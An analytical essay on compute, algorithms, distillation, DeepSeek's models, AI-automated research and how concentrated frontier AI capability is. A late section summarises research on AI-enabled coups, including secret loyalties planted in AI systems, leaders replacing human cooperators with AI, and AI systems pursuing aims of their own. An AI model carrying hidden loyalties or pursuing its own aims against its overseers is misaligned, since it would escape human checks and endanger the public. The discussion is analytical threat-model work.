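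This result depends on a guess about GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate equivalent to about $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations. A commenter on the MIRI post gives about $2 \times 10^{26}$, a twentieth as much. With the lower figure, compute would explain about 1.9 of the 2.5 points instead of more than the full 2.5. It would still be the largest factor, as it was when Mertens and colleagues left out every model whose compute figure came from the same outside source.

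Developers differed greatly in how efficiently they used compute. Compared with small developers, Microsoft and Nvidia got an estimated 60 times as much out of each unit of compute, OpenAI about 10 times and DeepSeek 2.3 times. However, the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are so imprecise that these companies may have had no advantage. Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for size, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

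The biggest advantages therefore belonged to companies known for small, efficient models rather than to those at the frontier. Some of that efficiency came from larger models. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on text that larger models had generated. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the smallest recent model to reach a low threshold, needed a fiftieth of the compute of the first major model to reach it, but that figure excludes the training of the larger model that Nvidia cut down and distilled to make Minitron.

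"Developer effects" are therefore a mixture of algorithms, private data, engineering skill and access to a good teacher model, which the study cannot separate. The study also leaves out reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added ten, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute remained the most important factor. On a mathematics test, shared progress gave an 11-fold gain instead of 7.5-fold. Much of the progress since March 2025 has come from reasoning and from training on mathematics and code, so the 80 to 90 per cent figure may overstate what compute alone contributes today.

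Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. The evidence supports this for the period they studied. It also suggests that secret methods are more useful for making a good model cheaply than for making the best one.

### Could limits on chips slow down discovery?

Better algorithms weaken chip controls, but researchers need chips to find better algorithms. If that research required very large numbers of chips, controls would slow the targeted country's progress on algorithms as well as its training runs.

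*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough detail, Barnett calculated the total compute used in its experiments and the combined speed of the hardware. The inventors of the transformer, for example, used a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

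Barnett also found that capping compute at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have prevented about half of these discoveries, as would a cap of eight H100s. Actual export controls are far less strict. He concludes that they are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for the experiments.

Barnett's figures leave out a lot of compute. The papers report the experiments that worked but not the failures before them, and other teams often had to repeat a result at a larger scale before anyone trusted it. Barnett also had no access to the methods of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which run the largest experiments. The compute used to develop a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the median one in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s.

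Gundlach and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. The disagreement arises partly because Barnett gives each of the 36 innovations equal weight, whereas Gundlach and colleagues find that two changes produced most of the gain. But the more important of the two, the transformer, is among the discoveries that a team with eight chips could make.

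A team with few chips can invent a major method but may not be able to recognize it, because a change that looks mediocre in a small model may work very well in a large one. The reverse also happens. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A developer under export controls can wait for a richer one to run the expensive tests and then adopt the methods that work, if it can find out what they are.

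### How methods leave a company

Publication is the simplest way for algorithms to spread. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett identified in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five and took the other twelve from elsewhere. The leading American companies now publish much less about their best models than they did in 2017, so fewer frontier methods spread this way. Researchers partly make up for this when they change jobs and take unpublished methods with them.

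Releasing a model's weights gives others the finished model and reveals its architecture, but not its training data or training procedure. Someone who downloads the weights can use the model for years without being able to build its successor.

Distillation lets a developer copy the abilities of a stronger model, the teacher, without copying the method that produced them. The teacher's answers are enough, but a developer that also has the teacher's weights can do better, because it can see the probability the teacher gave to each alternative for every word. Those probabilities are far more informative than the chosen word alone. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 40 per cent fewer parameters and about 3 per cent of the training compute.

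Distillation mostly helps followers because it lets them approach the teacher model's level with little compute, but someone has to use the compute to train the teacher first. A leader can use it too, by training a very large model privately and selling a smaller one distilled from it.

The last route is theft. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Thieves can also take the model itself. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta offered them to approved researchers. A rival that steals a frontier model's weights avoids the cost of training it but still needs chips to run it.

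Rivals can quickly reproduce a secret method even when nobody steals or publishes it. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released its first reasoning model, R1-Lite, ten weeks later, on 20 November, according to its list of releases. o1 had already shown that the approach worked, which was much of what DeepSeek needed to know.

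### DeepSeek from R1 to V4.1

DeepSeek is the best-known test of whether good algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. Its full R1 model, released on 20 January 2025, came close to the best American models, reportedly at a fraction of the cost, and American technology shares fell sharply. DeepSeek built R1 from an earlier model, V3, which it had trained on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Nvidia had designed these chips for China after the first export controls, with slower connections between them.

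Its next major version, V4, arrived as a preview on 24 April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, because it sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to the company's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The usual approximation for training compute gives

$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 10^{25}$$

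operations, about half the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released three years earlier. This leaves out post-training, but V4-Pro is a much better model than GPT-4, so DeepSeek and the industry clearly found ways to do more with the same compute. DeepSeek used more compute as well. V4-Pro took about two and a half times as much as Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from seven months earlier.

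V4 is also cheaper to run. When processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation for each new token as V3.2 and a tenth as much memory to store earlier text. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Qu in *China's DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model*. Prices also reflect profit margins, so the gap in efficiency is probably smaller than the gap in price.

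Mint's *DeepSeek is back* reports that V4-Pro matched the best American models at fixing software problems and scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 in competitive programming. On factual questions it scored 57.9 per cent, well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's 75.6. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5.5, only hours earlier. DeepSeek estimated from its reasoning tests that it was three to six months behind the frontier.

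DeepSeek's methods have kept improving since then. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model, released in September, whose base version matched V4-Pro's in the company's own tests while using far fewer parameters for each token. DeepSeek claims that the latest version, from 17 October, finishes tasks faster and with shorter answers (Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026)).

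Better algorithms did not end DeepSeek's shortage of chips. An efficient model attracts more users, and serving each of them takes compute. When DeepSeek launched V4, it said a lack of computing power severely limited how many customers it could serve with the Pro model, and that it expected to cut prices once new clusters of Huawei chips came into use later in the year (Investor.bg's *DeepSeek представя флагманския си AI модел една година след първоначалния пробив*).

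If methods improve threefold a year, compute grows fivefold a year and all developers use the same methods, a developer three to six months behind should have roughly a quarter to a half of the leader's compute. That seems like a lot for DeepSeek, which could not meet demand for its own product. DeepSeek may have had better methods than its rivals, it may have learned from their models, or its test scores may overstate its abilities.

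DeepSeek may also have had more chips than people assumed. According to 鉅亨網's *#DeepSeek 新聞*, a Taiwanese news page, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claimed in November 2026 that the published weights of six Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, contain traces that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell those chips to China, although renting them abroad was not clearly illegal until that month. If DePue is right, DeepSeek's record is weaker evidence of how far algorithms can replace chips.

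DeepSeek has shown that a company with good methods and limited hardware can stay within months of the frontier. In the 15 months between R1 and V4, it did not overtake the leaders, and it said it was still short of compute.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

Liu (2026) reports in *China's AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model* that Anthropic and OpenAI have accused DeepSeek of illegally extracting abilities from their models by distillation. The White House science office joined the dispute the day before DeepSeek released its V4 model. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with DeepSeek and would benefit from tighter restrictions on it. Only they have records of who sent their models which questions, so outsiders can't easily check the accusation. If a model sounds like ChatGPT, that is weak evidence of distillation, because the model could have picked up the style from the large amount of ChatGPT's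 writing on the public web.

The V4 report describes distillation from DeepSeek's own models. The company first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding. A single model then wrote its own answers, and training moved its word-by-word probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist, which served as its teacher. This method uses the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. OpenAI and Anthropic do not provide these to customers, so DeepSeek could not have used ChatGPT or Claude as the teacher at this stage. It could have used their answers earlier, among the examples it collected to train the specialists, but the report doesn't settle whether it did.

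The law gives developers limited protection against companies that train competing models on their models' outputs. Their terms of service forbid it, but a company that breaks the terms through someone else's account, from another country, is hard to identify and harder to sue. Copyright is a weak basis for a claim because American law does not protect text without a human author. An American developer that had trained on other people's books under fair use would also be in an awkward position arguing that training on its own model's answers was theft.

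Developers can use technical measures to make their models harder to copy. OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning, which withholds the most useful training material from copiers. Companies can also block accounts that send suspicious numbers of similar questions, or give their strongest models only to approved customers. These measures slow distillation, but a copier can spread its questions over many accounts. To prevent it completely, a developer would have to stop selling access to its best model and lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

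## How far one input can replace another

A developer short of one input can try to make up for it with another, as DeepSeek did when it used better methods on fewer chips. Whoever controls an input has little power over developers who can easily replace it, because withholding it does them little harm. But if an input is hard to replace, a developer can have plenty of everything else and still depend on whoever supplies it.

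Economists call two inputs substitutes if one can easily replace the other, and complements if they are mainly useful together. Taxis and drivers are close to perfect complements, since a company with one driver can't carry more passengers by buying a second taxi. Ranking compute above talent, or talent above compute, means little unless we know how strongly the two complement each other.

### A formula for substitution

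Suppose a company uses research compute $K$ and research labour $L$ to look for better AI methods. Economists often describe such a process with this production function:

$$Y = \left[aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

$Y$ is the amount of research, and $a$ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about $\sigma$ per cent more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes $Y = K^{a}L^{1-a}$.

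In the table, $a = 0.5$ and the company starts with one unit of each input, so $Y = 1$. The table shows how much research the company does if it adds labour but no compute.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

When $\sigma = 0.5$, $\rho$ is $-1$ and the formula becomes $Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L)$. If compute $K$ stays at 1 while labour $L$ grows, the second term approaches zero and $Y$ approaches 2. Adding labour alone therefore cannot more than double the research, so whoever holds the compute determines the maximum output.

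A company with unlimited chips and a fixed staff can't more than double its research either. Because the two inputs are complements, whoever holds the one that is harder to increase gains power. In 2026 that is usually compute, because a rich developer can hire people within months but may wait years for a data centre.

The formula also shows how an export ban could affect research. If a ban leaves a developer with a tenth of its former compute and the same staff, its research falls to 43 per cent of the old level when $\sigma = 2$, 32 per cent when $\sigma = 1$ and 18 per cent when $\sigma = 0.5$. To get back to the old level, it would need 2.8 times as many researchers when $\sigma = 2$ and ten times as many when $\sigma = 1$. When $\sigma = 0.5$, it could not get above 20 per cent however many researchers it hired.

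### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wanted to do. In that case,

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

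where $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. If companies bought much more compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages, $\sigma$ is high.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a commercial database that does not separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from company accounts where available, and otherwise from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites. They measured the price of compute by the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

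They had no direct figures for research compute. A press report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, at 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. But this estimate assumes that a unit of compute is equally useful for research whatever the size of the company's models. Researchers may need to test ideas on models close to frontier size, and those tests require more compute as frontier models grow. They therefore ran a second version using the number of near-frontier experiments a company's compute could support, instead of the amount of compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from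 zero, the value for perfect complements.

The results conflict because compute got cheaper while frontier-sized experiments got more expensive. For example, if compute becomes four times cheaper but frontier models need twenty times as much of it, a frontier-sized experiment costs five times as much. In the real data, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as it got cheaper relative to wages, which is how buyers behave when they substitute compute for labor. But the price of experiments rose faster than wages, so the same spending looks like that of buyers who could not easily replace experiments with labor.

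Whitfill and Wu got similar pairs of results when they left out 2024, when they used only DeepMind's data, and when they allowed for a possible other factor driving both wages and compute use. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first version gave 0.89 instead of 2.58. That is slightly on the complements side of 1, but too close to 1 to distinguish from it.

The first version has another problem. If it described research correctly, adding the size of frontier training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it enormously. The second version has worse data, though. It assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments a company can run is the same every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that only 10 per cent of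 OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, which would put the ratio of research to training compute closer to nine to one than one to three, although the categories may differ. The error would not affect the estimate if the ratio were equally wrong throughout the data, but nobody knows whether it was.

The assumption that useful experiments get larger as frontier models do is more realistic, so compute and research labour are probably closer to complements than the figure of 2.58 suggests, though the data cannot show how close. Whitfill and Wu both later worked on a larger study of AI research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

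No later study seems to have produced a better estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity below 1 between research tasks and leaves out the compute used for experiments. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounts for most of the progress at the frontier, but this does not settle the question because their finding concerns training models rather than discovering methods.

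Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could randomly give some teams more staff and others more compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But the answers would have to be very precise. In the worked example, doubling the labour raises research by 33 per cent if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if it is 2. Few managers could tell those apart, yet the difference would be enormous for a company that increased its staff a hundredfold.

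### Working around a shortage with smaller experiments

A team with few chips can run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run is just as informative, researchers can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one frontier run. Skilled researchers can also design their experiments more carefully and drop bad ideas before using any compute on them. This is the main argument that labour can replace compute, and the history of the transformer supports it, since its inventors needed only eight chips.

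Whitfill and Wu point out that extrapolating from small experiments does not by itself change the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. If researchers can always extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips, but adding researchers still helps only up to a limit. To remove that limit, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that experiments could shrink each year relative to frontier models.

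Extrapolation can mislead, however, because some methods gain with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. A method that works only at large scale is also no use to a developer that cannot train a large model. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until $A$ equals $T$. After that, a developer could make any number of discoveries and its models would not improve until it got more chips. Nobody claims that real models follow this formula exactly. But if they are anything like it, an excluded developer with brilliant researchers would accumulate methods that only its richer rivals could use.

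### AI systems as researchers

So far, compute and labour have come from different places. A developer buys or rents its chips and hires its researchers. Once AI systems can do research, a developer can also get labour by running a model on more chips. Whitfill and Wu write the total as

$$L = H + \frac{A K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

where $H$ is human labour, $K_{\text{inf}}$ is the compute used to run AI researchers, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, and $c$ is the compute that one AI researcher needs. They assume an AI system that can replace a human researcher completely, which does not exist yet.

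If AI could do the work of human researchers, a shortage of chips would do much more damage. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips could run a tenth of the experiments and a tenth of the AI researchers. Once its AI researchers outnumbered its human staff, it would do roughly a tenth as much research as the leader, whatever the elasticity of substitution. In the worked example, where the two developers have the same human staff, it could do between 18 and 43 per cent as much. China, which has many skilled researchers and few advanced chips, would lose much of the benefit of its researchers.

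This calculation assumes that both developers have equally good AI researchers. A developer with more efficient models would get more labour from each chip. The best AI researcher may also be a model that its owner uses only internally, so rivals could not rent it at any price.

Human researchers would also lose bargaining power. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, and that threat would have been much weaker if the company could have replaced them with more compute.

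AI would reduce some employees' leverage more than others'. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10 per cent at their old pace, the whole process would go ten times as fast, and its speed would depend entirely on those people. Each of them could do more damage by resigning than before, while colleagues whose work AI had taken over could do very little.

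*Efficiency vs Capability* treats two kinds of improvement separately. An AI system can come to need less compute to run, which gives a developer more AI labour for the same compute, or it can become able to do tasks that only people could do before. The first kind of improvement still leaves some tasks that only people can do, so those people keep their leverage.

### How much research Claude does at Anthropic

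In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how far it had automated its own research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic assigned levels using its internal work records, including Slack messages. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

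The 26% figure comes from a prototype that Anthropic designed and applied to itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk. Slack messages also may not reliably show who did the difficult part of a project.

Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, it measures Claude's share of Anthropic's research work, not the gain in speed. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

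### Has automation sped up progress?

The evidence published by September did not show a sustained twofold acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the technical report for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. On 5 November it estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The earlier estimate, in the report for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

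METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the share due to AI is very uncertain and that the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It also cautioned that the benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's staff also had some disagreements about the evidence.

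In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual output differs from the company's. But the gap between 12 and 1.9 could arise if labour and compute are complements. In the worked example, 12 times the labour gives 1.85 times the research with $\sigma = 0.5$, and almost five times as much with $\sigma = 2$. The close match at 0.5 is partly luck, since the example's weights are arbitrary, and the employees may have exaggerated.

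METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He meant this as a concern about safety as well as commercial secrecy. A leading developer can therefore try to keep its rivals from learning how to automate research.

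### The threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Every frontier developer now has some version of this loop, but control depends more on whether the loop can keep accelerating without more chips or people. If it can, a small lead could grow into a very large one. Otherwise, a leader has to keep adding inputs to stay ahead, and its suppliers keep their power over it.

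Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for a self-sustaining acceleration. Three effects, multiplied together, must exceed 1:

$$R \times U \times G > 1$$

$R$ is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to the research effort that goes into it. It is set at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. $G$ is how much a gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. $G$ is about 6.5, because multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. $U$ is how much each extra point increases research effort, and nobody has measured it well. With these values of $R$ and $G$, the condition holds if $U$ is more than $1/6.5$, or about 15 per cent per point.

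To estimate $U$, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point:

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

That is below 15 per cent, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but seemed to be getting stronger.

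The margin depends heavily on $R$. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses in its newsletter essay, and research effort grows as before, $R$ rises to $\ln 10 / \ln 3 \approx 2.1$ and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which is below the estimate of 9 per cent. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the calculation is more useful for showing what companies should measure than for ruling out an acceleration.

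METR's finding does not by itself contradict it. Anthropic could have doubled its pace once because its models became useful, without a feedback loop that keeps accelerating progress while inputs stay fixed. An acceleration could also be temporary. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, for example, AI can at most double the program's speed by improving the code. AI may also improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and much more slowly at other work.

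Limited compute could prevent runaway AI progress even if AI did all the research. Whitfill and Wu show that, if compute and labour are complements and compute is fixed, adding AI researchers produces runaway progress only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They consider that condition unlikely to hold, because if it did, human researchers alone could have started the same runaway progress.

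A different, financial loop already helps the leading companies. A better model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help make the next model better. Chipmakers and cloud providers can slow this loop by refusing to sell. They would have much less influence over a loop that improved algorithms on chips the developer already had.

### When leaders need fewer people

The loss of bargaining power could extend well beyond AI companies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need other people's cooperation. An army needs soldiers and a government needs officials, and if enough of them refuse to obey, they can stop a leader. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

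Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which this could let a small group seize power. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that other people install in an army or a government. Or senior people in an AI company or government could keep exclusive access to systems with superhuman ability in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to stage a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

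The argument concerns systems that surpass the best human experts, and the evidence from 2026 falls well short of showing such systems. Anthropic's staff supervised even the work that Claude led. In one future Anthropic has sketched, according to The Decoder, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. An executive in such a company would need far fewer people to cooperate, but would still need some.

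A leader would also need outsiders to supply the chips, generate the electricity and repair the data centre, because AI software cannot do the physical work. This dependence is a serious obstacle for a company's executives but a weaker one for a head of state, who may already command the police and be able to take over a data centre by force.

Critics can also point out that the leader's opponents would have AI too. If several companies have systems of similar quality, none gives its owner a decisive advantage. The argument is therefore much stronger if research automation lets one developer get far ahead. But a narrow gap between companies does not prevent power from becoming concentrated inside one of them, where a few executives could use a new model for months before anyone else had access. At Anthropic in 2026, ordinary employees were using the unreleased models, so this had not happened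 there.

Another objection is that a leader may not be able to trust the AI. Systems capable of running an army might pursue aims of their own, and a leader who had dismissed the soldiers would have nobody left to stop those systems. This makes a successful coup harder, but the AI could still endanger everyone else.

It is also unclear how much protection is lost when AI replaces people. Soldiers and officials have often obeyed unlawful orders, and staff may use their leverage to strengthen a leader, as OpenAI's did. Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders more consistently than people do. Whether they do depends on who decides what the systems are trained to refuse and whether anyone else can check.

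Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI companies to adopt and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. These measures would make leaders depend on other people again. But using several providers would be a weak check if a leader could drop one that refused and give its work to another.

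## How concentrated frontier capabilities are

Automated research would make a company very powerful if that company got far ahead of the others. By September 2026 no company had. OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest-scoring public models, less than a point apart on a widely used index, and six other companies were roughly four to six months behind them. But these scores cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies also have models they keep private or share with a few partners.

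### Ways to measure concentration

Counting the developers near the frontier is easy, but the result depends on how "near" is defined. A count also doesn't distinguish a company that has just caught up from one that has led for years. Measuring how long each leader stays ahead does distinguish them, but it doesn't show how large the lead was.

The lag, the number of months a follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached, is more useful for judging control because it shows roughly how long a leader could withhold an ability before someone else offered it. But it is an average over many abilities, and a follower can match a leader's old test scores while doing worse at work the tests don't cover.

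All three measures leave out the gap between the models a developer has and the models it releases. Outsiders can rarely measure that gap because they would need access to the unreleased models.

The best public source for the first three is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results from at least four of those benchmarks. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about eight points. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress at the frontier.

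### Seventeen leading models from three companies

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the top score, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI found that their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

New models took the lead 17 times, but OpenAI often overtook its own models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes all 17 as the lead changing hands and as a sign of much fiercer competition. The table groups the leading models by company, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

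| Company | Leading models after GPT-4 | Days in the lead | Longest unbroken lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 668 | 216 days |
| Anthropic | 3 | 208 | 84 days |
| Google | 2 | 39 | 23 days |

Only nine of the 17 changes in the top-scoring model moved the lead to another company. OpenAI led for 73 per cent of the period, including seven consecutive months in 2025, when four of its models held the top score in turn. A typical model lost the lead within weeks, often to another model from the same company.

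Some of these leads may not be real. Epoch AI counts a model as the new leader if its score is higher by any amount. Claude Fable 5 took the lead for Anthropic in June 2026 with 162.5 points, against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but each score is uncertain by about plus or minus three points. If Epoch AI counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would have lasted longer. It also recalculates old scores when it adds benchmarks. Its July analysis had already counted 17 leading models without Fable 5, so at least one narrow lead seems to have disappeared by September.

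The lead has probably changed hands again since then. Globaia, a website that plots Epoch AI's data, later showed a top score of 174 and 12 changes in the leading company since March 2023. If both counts are based on the same leading models, the lead has changed three times since the summer.

### How many developers are close behind

The next table lists each developer's best public model in the same data. The last column shows the time from the first release of a higher-scoring model, by any developer, to the release of the listed model.

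| Developer | Best model by mid-August 2026 | Score | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 |
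| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 7 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 16 |

Two developers are within two points of the top score, four within six points and eight within eight points. The table can therefore be used to argue either that AI is a duopoly or that it is competitive. The first two companies are fairly clearly ahead of the next six, but the order of those six is uncertain because their scores differ by about two points, which is roughly the uncertainty in each score. Artificial Analysis, for instance, ranked Meta third in September.

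Google is probably more capable than its position suggests, because Flash is its line of smaller models. A developer's lag also grows between its releases. Moonshot was four months behind when it released Kimi K3 in July, but six months behind by 1 September because it had not released anything better.

### The open-weight lag

A developer can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it, so the time open-weight models take to catch up with the leading companies' models is a rough guide to how long those companies can decide who gets a new ability.

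Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by four months on average between January and late May 2026. For each day, its researchers found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. If the open-weight model beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, they treated it as having caught up.

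This rule is generous, since a model could lose 94 per cent of the comparisons and still count as level. When the open-weight model had to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the six-month estimate seems more accurate.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even that estimate could be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a visual test about assembling IKEA furniture, in which open-weight models were about seven months behind.

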